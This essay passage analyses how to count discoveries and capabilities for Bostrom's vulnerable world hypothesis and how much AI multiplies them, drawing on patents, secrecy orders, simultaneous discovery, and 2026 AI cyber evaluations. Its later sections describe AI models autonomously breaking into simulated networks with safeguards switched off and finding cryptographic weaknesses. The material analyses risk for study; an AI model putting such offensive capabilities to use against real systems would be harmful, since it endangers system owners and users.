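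Some journals and funders check research for dual use, meaning that people could use it to cause serious harm as well as for its intended purpose. The share of manuscripts or projects they flag depends on their rules, so it is not a reliable estimate of the hazard. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts a year and flags any that involve a pathogen on its list. If it adds pathogens to the list, it might go from flagging ten manuscripts a year to twenty, even if the manuscripts are no more dangerous than before. Reviewers can also disagree about the same manuscript, particularly when the harm would require several further discoveries.

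A flagged manuscript is also very different from a black ball. Editors may flag work that could help someone poison a few people, far below Bostrom's threshold of devastating civilization. They can also miss something much worse, because they can only look for dangers they recognise. A reviewer in 1933 would have had no reason to flag Rutherford's remarks about nuclear energy, which led Szilard to the chain reaction. When a review works, authors remove the dangerous details or withdraw the paper, so a high rate of flags may accompany safer publications.

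AI could change the rate of flags simply by overloading reviewers. The 40,363 submissions to arXiv in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. If a journal's submissions double but its number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers have half as much time for each manuscript and may miss dangers they once would have caught. The share of papers they flag could then fall while the share that are dangerous rises. It would be fairer to give the same reviewers a random mix of papers from before and after the surge, with the dates removed, and ask them to apply the same rules to every paper. That would at least show whether recognisable dangers had become more or less common per paper.

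## Counting inventions and discoveries

Counting inventions avoids some of the problems with counting papers. A team cannot raise the count by splitting one invention into five articles, a replication adds nothing, and a secret weapon counts even though nobody publishes it. But nobody keeps a full register of inventions, and making one would require rules for deciding when two people have invented the same thing and when one person has invented several.

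### The dispute over simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Scheele and Priestley each isolated oxygen. Ogburn and Thomas took this as evidence that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a society has the knowledge it depends on.

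Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries look single only because the other researchers gave up when they saw that someone had beaten them. Henry Cavendish and Carl Friedrich Gauss left other results unpublished, and later scientists rediscovered them. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples in detail, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more.

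If Merton is right, many draws were repeats long before AI, and adding up everyone's successes overstates the number of new balls. But his view is hard to test, because we can explain almost any discovery made by only one person or team by saying that others were pursuing it too but stopped.

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that such lists confuse a class of inventions with its members. Several Americans built steamboats in the 1780s, but John Fitch's moved by mechanical oars and James Rumsey's by a jet of water, so they are the same invention only if we describe them loosely.

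Don Patinkin, also an economist, argued in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983) that people have discovered an idea only if it is part of the main message of their work, and not just a remark that later readers find significant. He therefore denied that other economists of the 1930s had independently discovered John Maynard Keynes's general theory, although some had published similar passages.

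The choice between these views changes the date of the discovery of nuclear fission. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the nuclei without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but neither she nor anyone else followed this up. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it. Described loosely, fission was discovered in 1934, but by Patinkin's rule it was discovered more than four years later. His rule suits the urn model better here, because nobody could plan a bomb based on a result that everyone had misinterpreted.

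A rediscovery can also matter more than the original discovery. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, mentions the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its component frequencies, which scientists rediscovered while looking for a way to detect nuclear tests. Gauss had worked out the method in about 1805, but it transformed signal processing only in the 1960s, when people had computers to run it on. A rule that ignores repeats would date this draw to about 1805, more than 150 years before the method began to have large effects.

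### Four telegraphs

The electric telegraph, which is on Ogburn and Thomas's list, shows how much the count depends on the description. In St Petersburg in 1832, Pavel Schilling demonstrated a telegraph that used electric currents to turn magnetic needles. In London in 1837, William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented one with needles that pointed to letters on a board. At about the same time, Carl August von Steinheil in Munich built a telegraph that printed dots of ink, and Samuel Morse in New York built one that marked a moving strip of paper.

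The table shows how many new inventions these four machines count as under different rules. The count in the first row is zero because Samuel Thomas von Sömmerring had already sent messages by electricity in 1809, using the current to make bubbles in acidified water.

| Two telegraphs are the same invention if they | New inventions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| both use electricity | 0 | 4 |
| both use electromagnetism | 1 | 3 |
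| also show the message in the same way, by needles or by marks on paper | 2 | 2 |
| have the same apparatus | 4 | 0 |

It is also doubtful whether all four inventions were independent. Cooke started work after seeing a copy of Schilling's telegraph at a lecture in Heidelberg in 1836.

In 1854, the US Supreme Court had to choose between a narrow and a broad description of Morse's invention. Morse had claimed the use of electromagnetism to mark characters at a distance, with any machinery. The court upheld his patent on the system he had built but rejected this broader claim, partly because someone might later find a better way that used no part of his system.

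How finely we describe inventions also changes the AI multiplier. Suppose inventors produce 10 kinds of device a year, in 4 versions each, and AI raises this to 12 kinds in 20 versions each. The multiplier is 6 if we count every version as an invention, since the total rises from 40 to 240, but only 1.2 if we count kinds.

Loose and strict descriptions of an invention both cause trouble for the urn model. Bostrom's easy bomb and the real atomic bomb are both nuclear weapons, so under a loose description they count as the same ball, although the first is black and the second is grey. A strict description separates them, but it would also turn a thousand recipes for the easy bomb into a thousand black balls. The first recipe would do nearly all the damage to civilization's prospects, because the damage depends on what people become able to do.

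### Patent offices and expert lists

Patent offices have to decide what counts as one invention, and their main rule is "unity of invention". The Patent Cooperation Treaty lets inventors seek protection in many countries through one application, which may cover only one invention or a group that shares "a single general inventive concept". The inventions in a group must share a technical feature that is new compared with earlier technology. In an example from the treaty's guidelines, a new lamp filament, a lamp that contains it and a searchlight that contains the lamp count as one invention because all three include the new filament.

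If an examiner then discovers that the filament is old, the lamp and the searchlight may have nothing new in common, and the same application can count as two or more inventions. So the number depends on how well the examiner searches the earlier literature. If AI made these searches more thorough, the count could change even if inventors did nothing differently. The rule also serves the administrative purpose of stopping applicants from getting several searches for one fee.

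Most people who count patents count applications, but one invention can have several applications. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Patents data at a glance* includes continuations and divisionals in its inventory of new applications. A continuation makes further claims about an invention that the applicant has already described, while a divisional covers part of an earlier application that contained too many inventions. The law firm Vorys reported from the office's figures for 2021 that the number of continuations had tripled in a decade. Applicants were therefore dividing their inventions more finely, so an application later in the record represents a smaller part of an invention than an earlier one does.

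According to a USPTO budget document, the office expected 634,000 applications in the 2026 fiscal year, but only 483,000 of them were new filings. The office separates new filings from requests for continued examination, in which applicants pay to keep an existing application going (USPTO, *Patent Stats*, 2025).

New patent filings rose by only 2 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, to 475,233, according to testimony from USPTO (2026). An AI multiplier much above one is therefore unlikely for American patents up to September 2025. The jump in arXiv papers outside computer science began only in December 2025, and inventors often need longer than authors to produce something worth filing. American figures also cover only part of the world's inventions, since applicants filed 3.6 million patent applications worldwide in 2023, according to the European Patent Office.

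Another approach is to ask experts which innovations were important. Researchers at the University of Sussex asked about 400 experts to name the significant innovations in British industry from 1945 to 1983, and got about 4,400, or roughly 110 a year. A study for the US Small Business Administration instead collected announcements of new products in trade journals, and counted 8,074 innovations for 1982 alone. That is about 70 times the British yearly rate, but the American economy was only several times as large, so most of the difference must come from how important something had to be to make the list.

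Expert lists leave out most minor variants, so they would probably give a lower AI multiplier than patents do. The estimate would also come late, since experts often need years to see which inventions mattered. More fundamentally, such lists fail the first test for a unit, because experts judge importance partly by consequences, including any disasters.

### Finding what others have already found

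Whatever counting rule we use, more attempts at discovery will produce more repeats. The usual mathematical model is the coupon-collector problem, in which someone gets a random coupon in each packet and wants a complete set. The first few coupons are nearly all new, but the last few take a very long time to find. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2017) uses a version of this model to explain why the discovery of mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets slows as fewer remain to be found.

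Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach in some field, and that each attempt finds one of them at random, with all of them equally likely. The chance that one attempt misses a particular discovery is 0.999, so the chance that *T* attempts all miss it is 0.999ᵀ. The expected number of distinct discoveries is therefore

1,000 × (1 − 0.999ᵀ)

With 500 attempts, this gives 394 distinct discoveries and 106 repeats. With 5,000 attempts, it gives 993 and 4,007. Ten times as many attempts produce only about 2.5 times as many discoveries. If one of the 1,000 is a black ball, the chance of finding it rises by the same factor, from 39 to 99 per cent.

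The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared a similar model with Merton's data in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two men reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, close to the 179, 51 and 17 that Merton and Barber found. The model gives only about four cases with five or more men, but they found 17 with five or more discoverers. Some discoveries may be much easier than others, or those entries may have used the loosest descriptions. The overall match is not strong evidence for the model, because Merton and Barber did not pick their cases at random and Price could choose the number of men and apples.

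AI systems often work on the same problems, especially famous ones. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about related results with Levent Alpöge only hours earlier. Buckmaster also described his interactions with OpenAI, so the two efforts may not have been independent. The results also differed. Merton would probably have called this a multiple, but Schmookler would have wanted to compare the theorems first.

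Repeats should be even more common when companies run many copies of one model. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt each. Someone who gave the same prompts to the same model would probably get many of the same theorems. That would double the number of successful attempts but add few discoveries.

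Copies of a model are also likely to pursue the same ideas, so some discoveries will come up far more often than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 discoveries are so obvious that they account for 90 per cent of the attempts. Then 500 attempts would find about 148 distinct discoveries, and 5,000 would find about 484, or 3.3 times as many. A black ball among the obvious 100 would almost certainly turn up in either case, but the chance of finding one among the other 900 would rise from about 5 to 43 per cent, nearly eightfold. So a tenfold increase in attempts can increase the danger by anywhere from almost nothing to almost tenfold, depending on how hard the black ball is to find.

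Vempaty and colleagues found that random errors by the search technology can speed up discovery when people already know the common items, because a mistake sometimes leads to a rare item. Similarly, a varied group of AI systems might discover more than an equal number of copies of the best system would.

The coupon-collector model assumes that the set of possible discoveries is fixed. Bellina and colleagues use an urn in which drawing a new colour adds further new colours, since each discovery makes others possible. With their formula and settings, starting from one discovery, 500 attempts yield about 55 distinct discoveries and 5,000 yield about 387. Ten times as many attempts therefore yield about seven times as many discoveries, compared with 2.5 times as many in the fixed set. The coupon-collector model is probably better for a list of well-known problems, and the growing urn for open-ended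 research over a long period.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a draw

Even one discovery can be hard to count. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

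We could count the theorem as the draw. That seems to make one draw, but the release proves five theorems, which cover both the original hypothesis and a generalised version (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Under the patent rule, they might still be one invention if they all depend on the same new step. The theorem was also unusual because mathematicians had used it for decades before it was proved, by deriving results that hold if the hypothesis is true. The proof made those results certain, but anyone willing to trust the hypothesis could already have relied on them.

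Alternatively, we could count the proof as the draw. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the theorem statements are identical to the original ones. The compact version is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original, so lines of code are a poor measure of how much someone has discovered. It is a second proof only if we count texts rather than arguments, because Sernau rewrote the existing proof instead of finding another. We could also count the separate definitions and results on which the five theorems depend. One of the programs that checked the original went through 1,484,729 of them, though some were already in Lean's library.

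The method might matter more than either, because mathematicians can use a new method on other problems. But it is not clear that people have the method yet. Alpöge released no ordinary written proof. According to Torres, he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. An expert told Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI models, was 265 pages long by 22 November and still incomplete. It reduces the central inequality to 13 simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them, and relies on the Lean code for the missing steps.

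The Riemann proof may not contain a new method. The neuroscientist Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, from what mathematicians know so far, the proof seems to use only familiar kinds of mathematics, which would make it a very large combination of existing ideas. But the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining "the new ideas in this proof", so they evidently expect to find some.

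If a draw requires people to understand the method, this one had not yet happened in late November. If an AI system only has to be able to use the method, the draw may have happened already. Claude and Sernau's team shortened the proof so much in five days that this is some evidence it had, though a programmer can also shorten code by removing repetition, without following the argument. The second rule is safer for a dangerous technology, because someone could use an AI system to build a weapon that no human understood.

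AI may also have changed the timing of this draw more than the number of draws. Zador notes that only weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that people and AI together might make further progress on the hypothesis around 2050. If mathematicians would have proved it by the end of the century without AI, AI adds a draw to the count for 2026 but not to the count for the whole century.

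### Secrecy orders and the hazard per patent

The US government screens patent applications for danger, so patents might seem to offer a direct measure of hazard. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can block a patent and forbid the inventor to tell anyone about the invention if they think disclosure would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's figures for new secrecy orders each year, and an earlier table from the Federation covers 2017. The table below divides the number of new orders by the number of applications the office published, which comes from StatNano's *Published patent applications in USPTO*.

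| Year | New secrecy orders | Published applications | Orders per 10,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 132 | 374,731 | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 45 | 413,535 | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 61 | 410,297 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | 87 | 418,119 | 2.1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 418,249 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 356 | 430,778 | 8.3 |

The ratio is approximate, because the orders are for fiscal years and the office publishes most applications about 18 months after the inventor first files. Dividing by new filings gives 7.6 per 10,000 for 2024. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives about 50 orders for 600,000 applications a year, or 0.8 per 10,000. The figure of 50 orders is close to the official number for 2020 but far below the one for 2024.

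Secrecy orders are probably a poor measure of how dangerous American inventions are, because the number of new orders per patent filing changes too quickly. It rose more than sevenfold between 2020 and 2024, then appears to have fallen sharply in 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an anonymous web page, gives only 102 new orders for 2025, or about 2.1 per 10,000 new filings. The page is a weak source, but its figures are consistent with the official total for the year before.

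The details of the 2024 increase suggest a different explanation. Orders requested by the Navy rose from 55 to 168, and those requested by the Air Force rose from 43 to 113, while orders on private inventors fell from 25 to none. Nestor explains that most orders apply to inventions by the government or its contractors. The increase could therefore reflect more military research, more patent applications from that research, or stricter reviewers, and we cannot determine which from the yearly totals.

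Changes in the criteria can also change the number of orders. Nestor describes a 1971 list of the kinds of invention that officials had to review, which includes chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government keeps the current list secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a change in the number of orders comes from a change in the rules. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) points out that the public therefore does not know the scope of the system.

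Officials can also change their minds about thousands of inventions at once. According to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an encyclopedia article on the law, the patent office lifted 6,575 wartime secrecy orders after 1945, but nearly 2,400 were in force again by 1951. The government lifted the orders because it was less worried about what an enemy might do with the inventions, not because they had become harmless, and the Cold War then gave it new reasons to worry.

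Secrecy orders can also miss dangerous inventions. Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and wanted the government to keep it secret. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that the War Office saw no reason to do so. Szilard then offered the patent to the Admiralty, which accepted it in 1936 and kept it secret. If we counted dangerous inventions by their secrecy orders, whether we included the idea behind the atomic bomb would depend on which department he asked.

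## Counting capabilities

If each draw is a new capability, a thousand recipes for an easy nuclear bomb are one draw, because they all give people the same ability, even though they could count as a thousand inventions. Counting capabilities also fits the vulnerable world hypothesis best, because Bostrom's exact statement of it is about the capabilities that civilization attains, regardless of which discoveries lead to them.

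### Task, actor and cost

A capability is something that a given class of actors can do at a given cost. "Making a nuclear weapon" specifies the task but not the actors or the cost. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. So some governments have the capability to make a bomb at great expense, but terrorist groups do not. If a terrorist group could make the same bomb for $10,000, that would be a different capability.

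Bostrom compares three imaginary technologies to show why this matters. With "very easy nukes", anyone could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and civilization would clearly be vulnerable. With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people would need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might not quite make civilization vulnerable, since most cities would probably survive. With "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team could spend a year making a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, and Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years.

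As an invented example, suppose that each year one in a million of those able to carry out an attack does so. If a billion people can make the kitchen-sink bomb, they destroy about a thousand cities a year. If half a million teams can manage the harder tasks, there is one attack every two years on average. Civilization could survive many small nuclear bombs at that rate, but not the first release of the biological agent.

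Whether a technology is a black ball depends on the combination of how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. The number of people with the capability matters so much because attackers do not have to coordinate.

AI companies now define some capabilities in a similar way. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This definition specifies the task and the actor, which is the model working alone, but not the cost or how many systems count as "many". After testing its Astra model before release, OpenAI could say only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

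Companies and governments mostly write such definitions for dangers they already suspect. A count based on them would omit surprises like Szilard's chain reaction, so it would fail the first test for a unit.

### Where one capability ends and the next begins

Cost and skill are continuous, so the number of capabilities depends on where we set the thresholds. A task might cost $10 million now and eventually cost $1,000. If we count a new capability each time the cost falls tenfold, there are four draws, at $1 million, $100,000, $10,000 and $1,000. If we halve the spacing on a log scale, to a factor of about 3.2, there are eight.

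Suppose the whole fall in cost carries an 8 per cent risk of disaster and every draw is equally dangerous. The hazard per draw is 2.06 per cent with four draws and 1.04 per cent with eight. Halving the spacing doubles the number of draws and roughly halves the hazard of each, while the total risk stays the same.

Using finer or coarser thresholds makes no difference to the AI multiplier if we use the same thresholds with and without AI. The choice of scale matters much more. Suppose the cost would fall from $10 million to $1 million in a decade without AI, but to $1,000 with it. If each tenfold drop counts as one draw, there is one draw without AI and four with it, so the AI multiplier is 4. If each drop of $1 million counts as one draw, there are nine draws without AI and about ten with it, so the multiplier is only about 1.1.

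Tenfold steps in cost seem to reflect the danger better than equal dollar steps, because a fall from $10,000 to $1,000 puts the task within reach of far more people than a fall from $10 million to $9 million. But tenfold steps are not equally dangerous either, since each puts the task within reach of a different number of additional people.

The same choice arises with real measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, estimates the "time horizon" of AI models in cybersecurity, which is the length of task a model can complete on its own with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capility is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of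 eight months.

Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 4.7 months. If each doubling is a draw, there is a steady rate of about 2.6 draws a year. If each extra hour is a draw, there are about 5 draws in the first year and 29 in the second, a nearly sixfold increase.

The February estimate was for an 80 per cent success rate, with a limit on how much text the model could process. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. We can therefore define the size of a capability only if we specify the resources available to the actor.

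The required success rate matters just as much. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compares two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 per cent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite". If we count success at each of the four levels as a separate capability, the number of new ones depends on the rate we require.

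| Success rate required | Capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol | Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 35% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One of AISI's own tests has the same problem. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was the first model with the capability if one complete attack is enough, but Opus 4.6 already had it if averaging half the steps is enough. Neither model has it if a model must complete the attack in more than half of its attempts.

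### Many findings from one ability

One ability can produce many discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Mythos Preview developed it with one researcher, who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system was at risk. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration.

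Mythos Preview also found better attacks on weakened versions of three ciphers, including the widely used AES, and made smaller improvements to attacks on three other schemes. With HAWK, these make seven discoveries but arguably only one capability, the ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic designs. Other models share this ability. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65 to 86 per cent of the easier schemes in a test called CryptanalysisBench, and 6 to 12 full-strength ones. Each broken scheme might count as a discovery, but five models with the same ability add at most one new capability and four repeats.

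A discovery can also reduce the work a task takes without giving anyone a new capability. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. If we counted each tenfold reduction in work as one draw, this discovery would count as nearly eight. The attack is also much faster than earlier attacks on larger keys, but it is still far too slow to use on them.

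Flaws in ordinary software are far more numerous. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI may not have found all of them, but a single new ability could clearly add thousands of draws if each flaw counts as one draw.

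The number of flaws found can also change while the testers' ability stays the same. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool of hidden flaws that programmers refill as they write new code. AI multiplies the share of the pool that testers find in a given time. In an invented example, a system has 10,000 hidden flaws and programmers add 100 a month. Testers find 1 per cent of the pool each month, which is also 100. If AI raises their share to 10 per cent, they find 1,000 flaws in the first month. The pool then shrinks, so they find only about 350 a month after a year and about 170 a month after two years. The AI multiplier for flaws starts at ten and falls towards one, although the testers remain equally capable.

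The danger from these flaws depends on how quickly people repair them. In Faghani's model, only some flaws need action, and each team can fix a limited number. If half the flaws in the example need fixing and the team can fix 300 a month, the backlog grows for six months to about 600. Before AI, the team could easily keep up with the 50 a month that needed fixing.

Repeated successes add nothing to a count of capabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that is harder to attack than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Those successes show that the model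 is reliable, but they count as only one capability, which GPT-6 Astra also has.

It is less clear whose capability this is. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and the network had no active defenders. So the result applies to OpenAI, testers with special access and anyone who gets round the safeguards, but not to every customer. Skilled human attackers could break into well-protected networks long before these models existed, so if we count only what somebody somewhere can do, the tests may not have revealed any new capability. They did show that a machine can now do this work without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

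### Spread without discovery

A capability can spread to more people without any new discovery. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining readily available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Defenders originally used some of this software to test their own systems. The AI agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers without these tools, and they cost little to run.

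The NCSC wrote that the tools provided "no new capability" to a typical attacker, but also that they contributed to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible if the first is about which tasks attackers could do and the second is about what those tasks cost. Attackers were doing familiar things, but more cheaply and on a larger scale. The autumn of 2026 would add no draws if we counted only new tasks, but it might add many if we also counted falls in cost.

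A week later the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It was about frontier models, the most advanced ones, whereas the earlier post was about tools attackers were already using.

Abilities that first appear in frontier models tend to reach cheaper ones within months. AISI compared models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's supervision. AISI warns that these results don't show whether open models will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are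 increasingly worried about cheaper and more efficient models.

People who have a capability do not always use it at once. In September 2026 software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported much the same in early November, three weeks before the NCSC announced a marked rise in attacks. Anyone who estimated attacks from the number of patches would have expected the rise months too early.

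Access to an AI model does not automatically give someone a capability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work takes practical skill as well as good advice, so we cannot count everyone with an AI subscription as able to do it.

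The trial is evidence against the assumption that a capability spreads to novices as soon as a model can describe the steps, but AI may still have helped the participants. With two groups of about 76 people, a standard statistical test would probably miss a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, which would double the number of people able to do the work. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger.

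### A new draw or a change of colour

When a capability spreads to more people, we could count that as a new draw or as a change in the colour of a ball already drawn.

Bostrom's own example supports counting a new draw when a task becomes easier. His easy bomb differs from the real one mainly in how many people could make it. If making a task easier never counted as a draw, discovering how to build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen wouldn't count either, because governments have had nuclear bombs since 1945. Bostrom also says that refinements in biotechnology come "under suspicion" when they let amateurs do what only professional laboratories could do before, which makes sense if each refinement could be a black ball in its own right. And the danger increases when access widens, so a count that stays the same leaves out the most important change.

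The argument for treating wider access as a change in a ball's colour is that people often gain access without anyone inventing anything, as when a company cuts its prices or someone leaks a file. It would be odd to call a price cut a discovery or to count it as a draw from an urn of ideas.

People can also lose a capability. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. If governments enforced this, many people would lose the ability to make DNA unsupervised, though everyone would still know how the machines worked. This loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can put a ball back in the urn, unless the ball stays out and its colour becomes lighter.

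If a ball's colour can change after it is drawn, a record of safe draws is less reassuring. Laplace's rule treats each past draw as a finished trial with a safe result, but a technique from 1990 that only ten laboratories could use might become a black ball in 2030, when ten million people can use it. Part of the danger would then be a state risk, which builds up over time and would continue even if people stopped inventing things.

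One compromise is to count a draw when someone discovers a cheaper way to do a task, and a change of colour when people copy or buy an existing method. The kitchen bomb would then be a new draw, while a price cut would not. This rule is hard to apply to AI models because a new model can make thousands of tasks cheaper at once, though its developers were not looking for a cheaper way to do any particular one.

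The vulnerable world hypothesis is about what people can do, so it is better to treat wider access as a draw. But this does not repair the argument about AI, which assumes that each ball has a fixed hazard for AI to multiply. The hazard of a draw that widens access depends on how many people gain access and what they want. The hazard is not fixed even if wider access is counted as a change in a ball's colour instead.

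### What AI multiplies

The AI multiplier may be small for the number of capabilities that nobody had before and very large for the number of people who have each one. Suppose that without AI, researchers would achieve ten such capabilities in a decade, and 1,000 people would have each one by the end. With AI, they achieve twelve, and a million people have each one. The table gives three ways of counting the difference. The second counts a draw each time the number of people with a capability grows tenfold, starting from one person. The third counts each person once for every capability they have.

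| What we count | Without AI | With AI | AI multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-ever capabilities | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Tenfold increases in the number of people | 30 | 72 | 2.4 |
| People with each capability, added together | 10,000 | 12 million | 1,200 |

Which multiplier matters depends on how a disaster would happen. If the danger is an accident the first time anyone uses a technology, as in Bostrom's strange-matter example, only first-ever capabilities count, and AI raises the risk by about a fifth. If the danger is that a few people would deliberately cause mass destruction, the number of people with the capability matters, and the risk could rise 1,200-fold, provided the resulting risk is still small. Neither multiplier is much use for estimating a danger like "safe first strike", in which a few governments that already have the weapons gain a stronger reason to use them.

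The evidence from cybersecurity in late 2026 fits this pattern, though nobody has measured either multiplier. The attack on HAWK was new to the world but threatened no working system, while the attacks the NCSC saw exploited familiar weaknesses and were doing real damage.

When more people gain a capability, more defenders gain it too. Horne said that AI lets people fix vulnerabilities faster as well as find them. But Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet reliable enough. The order in which people gain a capability can therefore matter as much as how many gain it. Bostrom argues that a one-month delay could be important if a technology creates a significant risk every month until people have defences in place. If a program's maintainers could use a new model for a month before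 attackers could, they might repair most of the flaws it can find. If both groups got the model on the same day, just as many people would end up with the capability, but attackers could start before the repairs were done.

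## Counting new design spaces

A single scientific discovery can make thousands of things possible at once, as a new AI model can. This suggests a coarser unit, the whole design space that a discovery or tool opens. We then count each newly opened space as one draw, however many things people later find in it.

### Opening a space and finding something in it

Nuclear fission is an example of a new design space. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction, he did not know of an element that would sustain one. Once physicists knew that uranium nuclei split, they could start designing reactors and bombs. The Hiroshima bomb, which fired one piece of uranium into another, and the Nagasaki bomb, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, were two designs found within that space. So were the later types of power reactor. A count of design spaces includes fission once, however many bombs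 and reactors were invented within it.

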